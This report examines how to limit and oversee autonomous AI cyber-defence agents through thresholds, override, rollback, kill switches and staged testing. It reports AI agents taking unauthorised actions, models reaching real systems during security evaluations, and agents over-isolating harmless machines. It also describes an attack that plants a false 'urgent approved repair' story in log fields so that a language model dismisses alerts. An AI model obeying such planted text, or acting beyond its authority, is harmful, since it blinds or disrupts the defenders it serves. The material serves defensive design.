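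Canale also compared automatic containment with human review of every alert. The automatic version contained 17 attacks, in a median of 8.9 minutes, and needed six human reviews a day. Human review contained 32, in a median of 28.7 minutes, and needed 76 reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day targeted harmless activity. The share of mistakes would probably be higher in practice, because the simulation had dozens of attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would face. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and the blast radius is small.

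### Waiting for more evidence

The base-rate problem is worst when an agent acts on a single alert. If a machine has a 1% chance of being compromised, and a type of alert is ten times as likely during an attack as at other times, one such alert raises the probability of compromise to 9%. A second raises it to 50% and a third to 91%, provided the alerts are independent. Waiting for more alerts makes mistakes rarer but gives the attacker time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposed choosing a waiting time before acting on a signal, because acting on every signal is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

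The mathematics of choosing when to act is called optimal stopping. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, applied it to a network that serves customers through a gateway. Their model repeats three steps every 30 seconds:

1. If no intrusion has begun, one begins with a probability of 1%.
2. The defender counts severe alerts, warnings and login attempts, and updates its estimate of the probability that an intrusion is under way.
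3. The defender either waits or takes the next action on a fixed list. The full list is to revoke users' certificates, block suspicious addresses and close the gateway to everyone.

The defender earns points while the service runs, loses points during an intrusion and gains points for acting against one. Its last action shuts down the service, which also ends any attack.

Hammar and Stadler proved that, for a defender with only one action, it is optimal to act whenever the probability of an intrusion reaches a certain threshold. The best policy therefore needn't involve acting at 40% but waiting at 60%. If the defender has several actions, the result also requires, roughly, that more alerts are always stronger evidence of an intrusion. Each action then has its own threshold, and the thresholds never fall as the defender works through the list. Closing the gateway, which comes later in the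 list, therefore needs at least as much confidence as revoking certificates.

The theorem doesn't give the threshold values. To find them, the researchers' software nudged the thresholds in opposite directions, simulated an attack with each version and moved towards the one that scored better. It repeated this over 10,000 training runs, using alert counts from an emulated network of 31 components.

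In tests against three scripted attackers, the learned thresholds stopped nearly all intrusions and rarely led the defender to act too early. They did much better than acting on every alert, and also better than an established method with a single threshold of 75%. The defender acted too early more often against the two stealthier attackers, whose alerts looked much like normal traffic.

This is good evidence that thresholds are a sensible form for such a policy, but a company couldn't copy the numbers. Each defender trained against a single attacker that followed a fixed script. People chose the order of the defender's actions, so it learned only when to take them. Intrusions also began after 50 minutes on average, and on a network where attacks are much rarer, the same alerts would justify much less confidence that an intrusion had begun.

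In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023), the attacker and defender both learned by playing against each other, rather than the attacker following a fixed script. The best strategies still used thresholds.

### Scores that aren't probabilities

The formula for isolation needs a probability, but a detector may supply only a score between 0 and 1. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right, so that 80% of the alerts scored 0.8 are real. Recalibration can correct a score by comparing the scores of past alerts with whether those alerts were real.

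A score calibrated in a laboratory can still be badly wrong on a live network. If half the events in the laboratory data are attacks, a calibrated score of 90% means that the evidence is nine times as likely during an attack as otherwise. On a network where one event in 100,000 is malicious, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.009%, which is below even the laptop rule's threshold.

The harm from an inaccurate score depends on how much the action costs. Suppose an agent reports 80% when the true probability is 50%. Isolating a laptop is right at either probability. But the agent also isolates a server, whose threshold is 75%, and each such decision loses the company £10,000 on average. Premise 4 is therefore much safer to assume for cheap responses than for expensive ones.

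Language models can state their confidence in words or numbers, but the number may be uninformative. In one of Canale's designs, a language model could close an alert as harmless only if its stated confidence was at least 90%. A small model that he trained for the job gave 90% for every answer, because all its training examples did, so the threshold blocked nothing. One version closed every alert for 15 of the 25 detected attacks whose handling depended on the model, so no analyst would have seen those attacks.

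The model couldn't make this mistake on another 102 attacks, because a fixed policy sent them to analysts whatever the model concluded. The policy selected rare, severe signals and alerts that earlier detectors had given a risk score of at least 0.9. Those scores weren't well-calibrated probabilities either, but they ranked alerts well enough for choosing which ones the model shouldn't be able to close.

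In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) present a system that checks a model's proposed actions for consistency with the network's constraints and with predictions of what would happen next, rather than relying on the model's stated confidence. If consistency is below a threshold, the system withholds the action and seeks outside feedback, for example by trying the action on a digital copy of the network. They prove that adjusting the threshold controls the risk of acting on a hallucination. Their system reduced recovery times by up to 30% compared with leading language models. A consistent plan could still be a response to a false alarm, so the company also needs a threshold on the evidence of an attack.

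### When thresholds go out of date

Like rules, thresholds can become wrong without anyone changing them. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of files and set its threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Over the next eleven months, the actual rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. At 0.62%, the company with a million daily events would get 6,200 false alarms a day instead of 1,000, and only 0.16% of its alerts would be real. That is too few to justify isolating even a laptop, but an agent that still assumed 1% of alerts were real would keep isolating laptops.

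The classifier's ability to rank malicious files above harmless ones hardly changed during this time, so a team that tracked only that measure would have missed the problem. Canale recommends watching how often the threshold triggers an alert. Monthly retraining kept false alarms below 0.2% in every month he reports except one, when they reached 0.34%.

Raising the threshold doesn't always help. Canale tested another classifier on harmless programs built with tools not represented in its training data, and the classifier gave 18% of them a malware score above 0.999. If a company's software supplier switched tools, an agent that acted only above 99.9% confidence could still remove many legitimate programs, which is another reason to cap its actions.

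### Attackers who exploit thresholds

An attacker who knows or guesses the thresholds can try to stay below all of them. Canale simulated this with groups of three faint anomalies a few hours apart, such as a login at an odd hour, an unfamiliar device and a small rise in file access. Simple signatures detected 25% of the groups. A method that added up the evidence about each person or service detected 70%, with about 30 false alarms a day.

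A patient attacker can stay below the threshold by spreading the steps of an attack over several days. Remembering evidence for longer can counter this, but harmless oddities then accumulate too. When Canale increased the time a suspicion takes to lose half its weight from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from about 10 a day to 120. He suggests a separate detector for slow attacks.

Attackers can also lower the score with a plausible story. In another of Canale's tests, an attacker could write text in fields that a language model would read, such as a command line or the reason for a request, and try again after seeing the verdict. Claiming that an approved team was making an urgent repair worked better than ordering the model to ignore the alert, which rarely worked. Among attacks that a smaller Gemini model hadn't already dismissed, the attacker got 56% dismissed within eight tries. Requiring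 90% confidence and a low risk score for dismissal reduced this to 30%. Gemini 4 was harder to fool, dismissing 17% without the requirement and 8% with it, though the attacker had only four tries.

An attacker can also do the opposite and push the score up, for instance by faking the signs of ransomware, so that the agent does the damage. Lohn and colleagues warn that agents could overreact to imagined threats, or that a creative attacker could deceive them in ways that wouldn't work on a person. No single threshold protects against both tactics, because lowering it makes this one easier and raising it helps an attacker who is hiding.

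Requiring two independent signs of an attack, as Kang and colleagues suggest, makes it harder to provoke the system into acting, but an attacker trying to hide then has to suppress only one of them. Estimates of the harm from isolating a server should also allow for deliberate provocation. If a competitor would gain from a server's outage, false alarms about that server will be more common than in past data. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* leaves such exploitation out of its model but notes that including it would shift the best balance towards more human review.

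### Levels of autonomy

Lohn and colleagues suggest giving agents different levels of autonomy for different actions, much as engineers do for self-driving cars. The level would depend on how complex the action is and how much harm an error could do. In the formula for isolation, the harm from an error is mostly *C*. Complexity matters because people find it harder to estimate *C* and *e* for a complicated action. Rebuilding a network's login system might have the same expected harm as isolating a server, but the estimate for the rebuild could be wrong by a factor of ten.

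They also suggest that levels could change with the threat, as the American military's DEFCON alert levels do. During a wave of ransomware, for instance, a company might let its agent isolate servers that normally need approval. This makes sense because attacks are more common at such times, so a given alert is more likely to be real. Like other permissions, the wider powers should expire automatically.

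Lohn and colleagues say that companies, not policymakers, currently set the levels. They want policy guidance that bases targets for an agent's capability and trustworthiness on the risk of the decisions it may make, with testing requirements to match. They leave room for each organisation's tolerance of risk, which makes sense because a government can't know what an hour without a particular server costs. But companies may also lack the information they need. Lohn and colleagues note that suppliers keep details of how their systems work secret to protect intellectual property, so a customer may be able to set a threshold at 0.7 but not find out what a score of 0.7 means.

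## Human intervention: override, rollback and shutdown

Thresholds send some decisions to a person, but an agent makes many others by itself, and some of those will be wrong. Premise 5 of the argument for control in advance was that people can notice such failures, stop the system and revise its limits. They can override a decision, roll back an action that has already taken effect or shut the agent down, but noticing and correcting a failure takes time. If an analyst notices after ten minutes that the agent has isolated a server by mistake, they can reconnect it, but the company will have been without it for those ten minutes.

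### Four control states

Kang and colleagues, who proposed the operating domain described under rules, also divide an agent's authority into four control states.

| Control state | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Propose actions for a person to approve | A playbook waits for an analyst's approval |
| Reversible action | Act by itself if people can undo the action within a set time | Isolate one machine for a few minutes |
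| High-impact action | Take serious actions that somebody authorised beforehand, with a compulsory review afterwards | Freeze the account that a critical service uses to log in |
| Halted | Almost nothing | Stay suspended until people have reviewed the problem |

An agent changes state in response to events such as alarms, overrides, emergency stops and updates that fail an integrity check. Kang and colleagues specify the new state for only some of these events. Their remedies for Scenario A, the migration that looked like ransomware, include two such changes. If a rollback fails in rehearsal or takes too long, the agent can't act by itself until staff have tested the rollback again. If an operator uses the emergency stop, the agent halts.

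All of these changes reduce the agent's authority. Increases in authority, like the loosening of rules, are better left to people. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval. The extension test that Kang and colleagues propose for emergencies is riskier by this standard because it widens the agent's powers automatically.

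A company would do well to give each playbook its own state. If the playbook for suspending accounts develops a fault, the company can limit that playbook to giving advice while the agent continues to isolate infected laptops.

The high-impact state is ambiguous. Its definition requires a review only after the action, but an agent that has to wait for the two approvals described in the section on rules is in the advising state. A company that adopts the framework should therefore decide, for each action, whether authorisation means a general permission given months earlier or a decision made during the incident.

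### The chance of an override in time

Kang and colleagues measure human oversight as a probability:

*P*(*s*, *t*) = probability that a qualified person can override within the time limit, given control state *s* and time *t*

They would estimate it from logs of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts, tests of the override channel and on-call records. Such an estimate is better than a design document that merely describes the analyst as "on the loop", because an auditor can check the number.

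The probability that an override arrives within a time limit is useful only if the limit suits the action. Suppose isolating a server takes 2 seconds, and 95% of acknowledgements at a company arrive within 90 seconds. If the company sets its limit at 90 seconds and counts an acknowledgement as an override, it passes the test suggested by Kang and colleagues, which requires 95% of overrides to fall within the limit. But by the 90th second the server has already been offline for 88 seconds. With a limit of 2 seconds, the probability would be close to zero. The limit should therefore depend on how quickly an action does harm. For this action, an override rarely prevents any harm, so control depends on rollback.

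An acknowledgement shows only that somebody has seen the alert. Suppose 95% of acknowledgements are in time, the override channel works 99% of the time, and an analyst recognises a mistaken action in 75% of cases. If these are independent, the chance of a successful override is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.75, or about 71%.

An average can hide the hours when staff respond least reliably. If 90% of alerts arrive in office hours, when staff acknowledge 99% of them in time, and the rest arrive at night, when staff acknowledge only 60% in time, the overall figure is still 95%. For an attack at night, the relevant figure is 60%. The formula includes the time *t* to account for this difference, but a company has to calculate the figure separately for nights and weekends.

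Making the agent wait before it acts raises the probability that an analyst can intervene in time. A delay of three and a half minutes would allow 90 seconds for acknowledgement and two minutes for review. That is acceptable against an intruder who takes the average 29 minutes to reach a second machine, but too long against one who takes 27 seconds. The company must also decide what the agent does if nobody answers, which at 3 a.m. may happen more often than not.

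### How much reviewing people can do

If an agent takes 60 actions an hour and each review lasts two minutes, the reviews take 120 minutes of work an hour, which fully occupies two analysts. Because actions arrive unevenly, the two would soon fall behind. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals, a third analyst brings the average wait down to just under a minute. Keeping three analysts on duty day and night takes 504 hours of work a week, or about 13 full-time staff before allowing for holidays and sickness.

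During an attack, the agent may take several hundred actions an hour while the analysts are busy with other work. The NCSC warned in May 2026 that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

Reviewers could save time by checking a random sample of actions. Checking one in six would take 20 minutes an hour. If 5% of the agent's actions were mistaken, it would make about three mistakes an hour, and the reviewers would have a 42% chance of seeing at least one in the first hour and an 89% chance within four hours. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover a persistent fault, but it would probably miss a single disastrous action, so reviewers should check every high-impact action and sample the rest.

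### What automation does to the people watching it

An analyst with plenty of time may still miss a machine's mistake. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence, or to overlook what it doesn't flag. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by giving students a simulated flying task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to report than students without it. Many also followed its wrong advice, even though their other instruments correctly contradicted it.

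People who stop making decisions can also lose situational awareness, their understanding of what is going on. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system that later failed. Those who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and decided more slowly after the failure. More involvement in the decisions reduced the problem, which is a reason to keep analysts practised even where the agent could do everything.

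These participants weren't security analysts, and an attack on a network is usually more ambiguous than an instrument reading. The effects could be weaker among professionals who have learned to distrust their tools, or stronger among those who have sixty actions an hour to check. Alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from too many alerts, should make the effects worse, since most alerts are false. The operational data on analysts' mistakes cited in *SIR-Bench* comes from security work, but it doesn't separate the effects of bias, fatigue and task difficulty.

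Explanations could help operators decide whether to override an agent. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that operators need to understand why an agent acted before they can make that judgment. They cite a review of human-AI teams which found that explainability was among the strongest influences on trust. They also cite work by co-author Allyson Hauptman, in which people trusted an AI teammate more if its designers had given it a concept of the team's ethical code. But if an explanation makes operators trust a mistaken action more, they will be less likely to override it.

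The same concern applies to adjustable autonomy, in which a person or a rule changes how much an agent may do while it is working, as in the four control states. Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded from 2022 to 2025, built prototypes with different autonomy modes and evaluated them with military users. *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), an article by Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led this research, describes the purpose as exploring how the modes could build trust and encourage adoption. It doesn't give the number of users or any results. Trust and adoption would also be incomplete measures of success, because a mode that leads users to accept more of the agent's decisions, both good and bad, may make the network less safe. A trial should count how often users accept the good decisions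 and how often they override the bad ones.

### What can be undone

If override usually comes too late, the damage from a mistake depends on how completely and quickly people can undo it.

| Response | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle traffic | Remove the limit | Some lost time |
| Isolate a desktop | Reconnect it | A few minutes of lost work |
| Isolate a shop's payment server | Reconnect it | Sales that went to competitors |
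| End a session | The user logs in again | The loss of unsaved work |
| Revoke everyone's credentials | Issue new ones to each person | Hours or days without access |
| Restore a machine from backup | Put back a copy of the disk, if somebody made one | Without a copy, the loss of recent work and traces of the intruder |
| Delete logs | Impossible without a copy | Missing evidence |

The same command isolates a desktop or a payment server, and both are reversed the same way, but the effects differ greatly. A company should therefore classify each action together with its target. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rating actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

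Kang and colleagues want staff to rehearse a rollback for every reversible action. The playbook should specify the rollback's dependencies, the privileges it needs, the order of recovery and how to check that it worked. The order matters because a server may not restart properly until the login service is back. Kang and colleagues also ask for a documented fallback for high-impact actions that staff can't fully reverse, which should leave the organisation at the lowest available risk.

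Measuring recovery from the moment rollback begins leaves out the time it takes somebody to notice and review the mistake. With 90 seconds for an acknowledgement, two minutes for a review and three minutes for the rollback, the server is offline for about six and a half minutes, but only three count as recovery time. If nobody notices for six hours, the recovery time is still three minutes. A company should therefore record the whole outage as well.

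Rollback can also be the wrong decision, because reconnecting the machine lets the attack continue if the alarm was real. An analyst who is unsure might reconnect only the one service the business needs. The cap on blast radius should reflect how many machines the help desk can restore in an acceptable time.

### The lockout in Scenario B

In the second of the two failures that Kang and colleagues imagine, people hear about a high-impact action too late. A company's staff log in with a password and a short code from an app. The app computes the code from a stored secret and the current time, and the login server repeats the calculation to check it. After maintenance, the clocks no longer agree, so the server starts to reject correct codes.

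The agent that protects the company's accounts detects a burst of failed logins and mistakes them for credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries large numbers of stolen passwords. Somebody has wrongly given the agent permission to revoke credentials across the whole organisation, so it revokes them all and locks everybody out. It alerts its supervisors only afterwards.

Kang and colleagues find four faults in the preparations, apart from the excessive permission:

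- The agent received no signal that maintenance was under way.
- Nobody had tested it on a case of clock drift.
- It escalated the case too late.
- It had no cap on its blast radius.

A quick override would have come too late for the company. If it had 4,000 employees and the agent revoked all their credentials in two seconds, everyone would need new ones even if a supervisor stopped the agent after 90 seconds. Ten people at the help desk, spending five minutes on each employee, would need more than 33 hours to issue them. They would first have to correct the clock, or the new codes would fail too. If the supervisor logs in with the same kind of code, the lockout may also block the override.

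The paper recommends removing company-wide revocation from the agent's authority. A supervisor in the security operations centre and the owner of the account system should both approve any high-impact action on accounts. During a clock fault or maintenance, the agent should either advise only or halt. It could still use narrower measures, such as limiting the rate of login attempts or blocking particular sources.

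The two approvers may well agree if their screen shows only "credential stuffing, 4,000 accounts at risk, revoke all?". The failed logins would look different if they could see that most came from employees' usual computers and that the passwords were correct. It would help to display the affected assets, uncertainty, consequences and rollback options, as Kang and colleagues ask. The most important information is probably the maintenance notice, which the agent never had.

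Step-up authentication, one of the proposed alternatives, asks a user for additional proof of identity. If that proof is another time-based code, it will fail too because of the faulty clock. Slowing down login attempts is safer because it does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

### Shutting the agent down

An emergency stop should work even when the agent or an attacker has damaged the systems around it. Kang and colleagues require at least two independent ways for a qualified operator to halt the agent. One could be an emergency account on a separate system. Two buttons on dashboards that share a login wouldn't count as independent, because Scenario B would disable both.

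Ending the agent's main process may not stop everything it has started. Agents built on language models can create other agents to do parts of a task, and these might keep running. In *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, Turner reports that the NCSC advises organisations to always be able to "pull the plug" at once. This can include cutting the agents' network access and their connection to the underlying model.

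Less drastic stops are often enough. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a soft pause, which suspends one problematic task without crashing the agent, and circuit breakers, which halt the agent automatically when a measure such as its rate of action passes a limit. Of these, only a circuit breaker could work within Scenario B's two seconds, and only if the agent revokes accounts one at a time, because a single command that revokes them all leaves no rate to measure.

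Stopping a defensive agent leaves the network less protected, possibly during an attack, whereas stopping a purchasing agent, for example, usually doesn't. An attacker therefore has a reason to trigger the emergency stop. The company needs a fallback, such as a few simple playbooks that isolate desktops when there is strong evidence they are compromised.

A shutdown plan must also cover what happens to the agent's earlier actions. If the agent halts with 40 laptops isolated, reconnecting them all could let malware spread, while leaving them offline could stop a department from working. It is safer to keep them isolated while a person checks them, starting with the ones people need most. If the agent was supposed to reconnect a laptop after fifteen minutes, a timer that runs separately from the agent should do so, or the laptop will stay offline after the agent stops.

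The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a technical standard for Australian government agencies, calls for kill switches and rollback that restore "the last known safe state". For a defensive agent, that state may be hard to identify, because the intruder may already have had full access to the network just before the agent acted.

### Whether approving each action improves safety

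The case for human approval is that a person may know something the agent doesn't, such as that maintenance is under way, and that an attacker who deceives the agent must then deceive the person too. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its preference for approval on 11 August, after an incident it linked to agents pursuing goals in unintended ways, and recommended that a human review, approve and monitor what agents do. Chismon, as described earlier, thinks a person must weigh each defensive action.

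Others think that human approval can't keep up. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) points to companies that will soon deploy agents by the thousands. Dotterrer and colleagues also cite research by Hauptman and others on high-risk settings, which indicates that AI doesn't always need a human in the loop to act in the spirit of the law of armed conflict. Agents may even avoid errors that people make under stress. That research is about a different kind of decision, so it supports the general possibility that AI can act well without human approval more than it supports any claim about isolating servers.

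The answer depends on how often the agent is right. The table shows how approval would affect 100 proposals if analysts approved 87.5% of the agent's correct proposals and rejected 75% of its mistaken ones, the midpoints of the ranges for alerts in *SIR-Bench*. The last column gives the break-even point, leaving out delay and the analysts' pay.

| Agent's proposals that are right | Mistakes prevented | Correct actions blocked | Approval helps if a mistake does more than this many times the harm of a blocked correct action |
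|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 95% | About 4 | About 12 | 3.2 |
| 99% | About 1 | About 12 | 16.5 |

As the agent becomes more accurate, requiring human approval prevents fewer mistakes but blocks slightly more correct responses. For isolating a laptop, approval makes the company less safe, because a needless isolation does little harm and a missed infection does a lot. If narrower measures can handle most real attacks, a mistaken company-wide revocation could easily do a hundred times as much harm as blocking a correct one, so approval is worthwhile even if the agent is 99% accurate.

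Analysts who see the agent's recommendation may not perform as well as assumed in these figures. If the agent is right 95% of the time, an analyst who approves everything unread will also be right 95% of the time, so a high rate of agreement is not evidence of careful review. A company could test its reviewers by occasionally adding a proposal it knows is wrong, on a practice system where approving it does no damage.

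Requiring human approval for every action wastes people's attention and delays containment, but requiring it for a few rare, disruptive and irreversible actions adds protection. People can also approve a group of actions at once, for instance by letting the agent isolate any desktop in the sales department for the next hour.

### The official advice of May and August 2026

The NCSC helped write the joint guidance of May 2026 and published its own interim advice on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The August advice followed several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. Martin reports that, over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly through basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials.

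| Subject | Joint guidance, May | NCSC's interim advice, August |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable uses | Low-risk tasks without sensitive data | Depends on how much autonomy the task needs and how much risk the organisation accepts |
| Serious actions | A person approves them beforehand | People oversee higher-risk uses, alongside technical limits |
| Uncertain cases | The agent stops and asks a person by default | Instructions say when the agent should stop and ask |
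| Gaining autonomy | In phases, with reductions after failures | Office hours first, then nights and weekends once the controls have worked |
| Emergencies | Interrupt the task and return to a version known to behave well | Halt at once, cutting network and model connections if necessary |

The August advice is more flexible about approval. According to Turner, it allows a human to be in, on or out of the loop, depending on the consequences of unexpected behaviour. The Digital Transformation Agency is stricter and requires Australian agencies to have a human in or on the loop. The August advice puts more emphasis on sandboxes, which confine an agent to certain machines and connections. It also warns against relying on instructions, which an agent may take too literally or lose when it compresses its record of a long task.

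Both documents are about AI agents in general, and some of their advice fits defensive agents badly. Hardly any containment is free of risk, so a company that followed the May guidance literally would use its agent mainly to advise. Stopping to ask is a safe default for an agent that pays invoices, but if a defensive agent stops, ransomware may keep spreading. It is also hard to tightly sandbox an agent that must reach every machine. The company could instead give the agent a separate, short-lived credential for each kind of action, which would limit the damage from a single fault.

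Trials in office hours are sensible because analysts can watch the agent, but they don't measure how it performs on a Saturday night, when there may be more backup jobs and fewer people to correct a mistake. During the trial, a company could also let the agent advise at night and compare its proposals with what the analysts did.

The Australian Signals Directorate's advice specifically on cyber defence is compatible with either document. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the directorate wants autonomy to increase only as confidence and assurance mature. The NCSC's plans for Cyber Shield are harder to reconcile with the May guidance. Computer Weekly reports that Cyber Shield's agents would find and defend against weaknesses without necessarily needing human intervention. The plans are consistent with the guidance if those agents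 act alone only on minor matters, which would not include blocking a domain for a whole country.

### Revising the limits after an incident

The company in Scenario B should immediately limit the account playbook to giving advice, even before anyone knows the cause. Its staff then need to use logs to establish what the agent detected, which version was running and when each person found out. These logs can also serve as evidence of fault.

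Correcting the clock prevents the same accident, but the agent could lock everybody out again after some other fault, such as a failed update to the login server. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a method called Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes in the whole system of people and software. In Scenario B, investigators using it would ask why the agent had permission to revoke every credential, why no cap applied and why the maintenance team had no way to notify the agent.

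Changing the rules is usually quicker than changing the agent. An engineer can remove a permission in minutes, whereas a trained agent may need more training, with uncertain effects on its other decisions. Dotterrer and colleagues note that people who can't explain an agent's actions lose the chance to improve it when something goes wrong. A firm external limit is useful in the meantime because it works even if the cause of the problem remains unclear.

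The revision can restrict the agent too much. After a lockout, managers might forbid the agent to suspend any account, and nobody would notice the problem until an attacker used a stolen account. Replaying past attacks, as suggested earlier for rules, would reveal the problem sooner. A narrower ban, on company-wide revocation only, would prevent the lockout and still let the agent suspend a single account.

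The May guidance recommends giving priority to cases in which a safeguard blocked the agent or a reviewer rejected its proposal. These near misses are likely to be much more common than serious incidents, so organisations can investigate them without waiting for an accident. The reviewer may have been wrong to reject the proposal, so investigators should check what happened next before they tighten a limit.

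Restoring an agent's authority takes more evidence than removing it. Even 60 correct decisions in a row may not be enough to justify letting the agent act by itself again. An agent that averages one mistake in every 20 decisions has almost a 5% chance of getting 60 in a row right, and decisions made on quiet days are little guide to how it would behave the next time the clocks disagree.

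## Testing whether the limits hold

A company can set sensible limits and still not know whether its agent will keep to them. Premise 6 of the argument for control in advance was that the deployed system stays within its limits, even under attack. To test this, a company needs to answer three separate questions:

- Does the agent defend well?
- Does it stay within its limits?
- Do the limits prevent unacceptable harm?

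An agent that stops 98 of 100 simulated attacks may still have broken its rules in ten of those runs by isolating a protected server. An agent may also obey every rule while its owner suffers serious harm. In the five-machine game of Hsain and Almuhammadi, the defender never broke either rule, yet the attacker held most of the machines on the most heavily linked network.

Showing that an agent keeps to its limits also takes many test runs. If it breaks no rule in *n* independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that its breach rate is below about 3/*n*. After 100 clean runs, the rate could still be about 3%. If each run represents one alert and the company gets 1,000 alerts a day, that could mean 30 breaches a day. Even this estimate holds only for situations like those in the tests, and attackers will look for different ones.

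### High scores and poor restraint

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested how well four language models handled simulated intrusions that began with a phishing email. Each model faced 40 scenarios. In each one, it had 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, and could isolate machines, block domains or reset accounts.

| Model | Average score | Runs with at least one wrong containment | Containments after checking trusted evidence about the target |
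|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 65% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 57.5% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 45% | 39% |

The model with the lowest score made wrong containments in the fewest runs. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but often acted against harmless targets too. The scoring encouraged this because it capped the penalty for wrong containments and had no penalty for missing the attack. Barnes warns that the total score isn't enough to decide whether to deploy a model.

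Newer models have replaced these four, so the percentages are out of date. The experiment also set no rule against acting without evidence, so it measured the models' restraint, not whether they obey rules.

### From a simulator to the live network

Testers can give an agent more realistic conditions, and more power, in stages.

| Method | What testers do | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
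|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run the agent against code that imitates a network | Behaviour over thousands of attacks, including destructive ones | Anything the code leaves out or gets wrong |
| Emulation | Use virtual machines with real software | Delays, failed commands and false alarms from real tools | The habits of real staff and the scale of a real network |
| Shadow running | Give the agent live data and let it recommend responses without acting | How often it would disrupt healthy machines | The effects of its actions |
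| Staged release | Let it act on a few machines, then on more | Real effects, while the damage is still limited | Rare faults and problems that appear only at full scale |

Testers can draw wrong conclusions from a simulator about human control as well as about defence. Rice and colleagues wrote a scripted supervisor for the fourth CAGE challenge that ordered agents to restore infected machines. Because the simulator silently discards orders to a busy agent, only 60.5% of the supervisor's orders to the KEEP agents and 35.8% of those to the H-MARL agents took effect. The researchers first concluded that H-MARL was much harder to direct. When they held each order until the agent was idle, about 99% took effect and most of the difference disappeared. Anyone testing an override should therefore count only the orders that agents carry out.

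Emulation can show how much trouble ordinary work causes for an autonomous defender. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, built a network of 37 virtual machines. Simulated staff sent emails and opened files while an automated attacker worked for two hours. Defenders could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The researchers measured the harm from what the attacker reached separately from the disruption the defender caused. They tested two versions of the attacker, one that explored widely and one that headed for the payroll server.

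| Defender | Wide-ranging attacker: attack cost | Wide-ranging attacker: disruption cost | Direct attacker: attack cost | Direct attacker: disruption cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Script that responds to every alert | 2,050 | 10,107 | 1,479 | 8,046 |
| Trained agent | 1,815 | 12,456 | 1,435 | 11,770 |
| Agent trained with some false and missed alarms | 3,032 | 5,565 | 1,655 | 4,157 |
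| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,141 | 815 |

The first trained agent limited the attack better than the other automated defenders, but it did so much damage itself that the total cost was higher than with no defence. Against the direct attacker, all three automated defenders did worse than no defence. False alarms were a large part of the reason. Adding the simulated staff raised the first agent's total cost against the direct attacker from 6,307 to 13,205.

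The people caused much less disruption, though only five took part and a two-hour exercise is easier than a night shift. Nyberg and colleagues consider their approach promising but still far from practical, mainly because the agents are so sensitive to false alarms. Their experiment helps assess harm but doesn't measure obedience, because the agents were free to use either response on any machine they could reach.

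Shadow running tests an agent on real false alarms without letting it disrupt anything. With the 1,000 false alerts a day from the section on thresholds, one week would give the agent 7,000 opportunities to recommend a needless isolation. Shadow running gives weaker evidence about attacks, because they are rare, and about sequences of actions, because the agent's recommendations are not carried out. If the agent recommends isolating one of two login servers, the server stays up, so the testers don't find out what the agent would have done next with only one left.

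A British trial used AI in a similar way for a different task, finding flaws in software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes how models searched the public code of nine government organisations for a month. The models produced 407 findings for £13,000 in usage costs, and staff decided what to do about them. The teams learned that agents could produce possible findings far faster than people could check them, which they couldn't have learned from a benchmark score.

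### Staged release and the CrowdStrike outage

In a staged release, the size and mix of the first group matter. If an agent's action crashes one laptop in 500, a first group of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including an affected laptop. A group of 1,000 has an 86% chance.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection data to Windows computers around the world without releasing it in stages. Its security software couldn't process the data, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. No autonomous agent was involved, but a defensive agent may need deep access to the machines it protects, as CrowdStrike's software does, so a fault in one could do harm on a similar scale.

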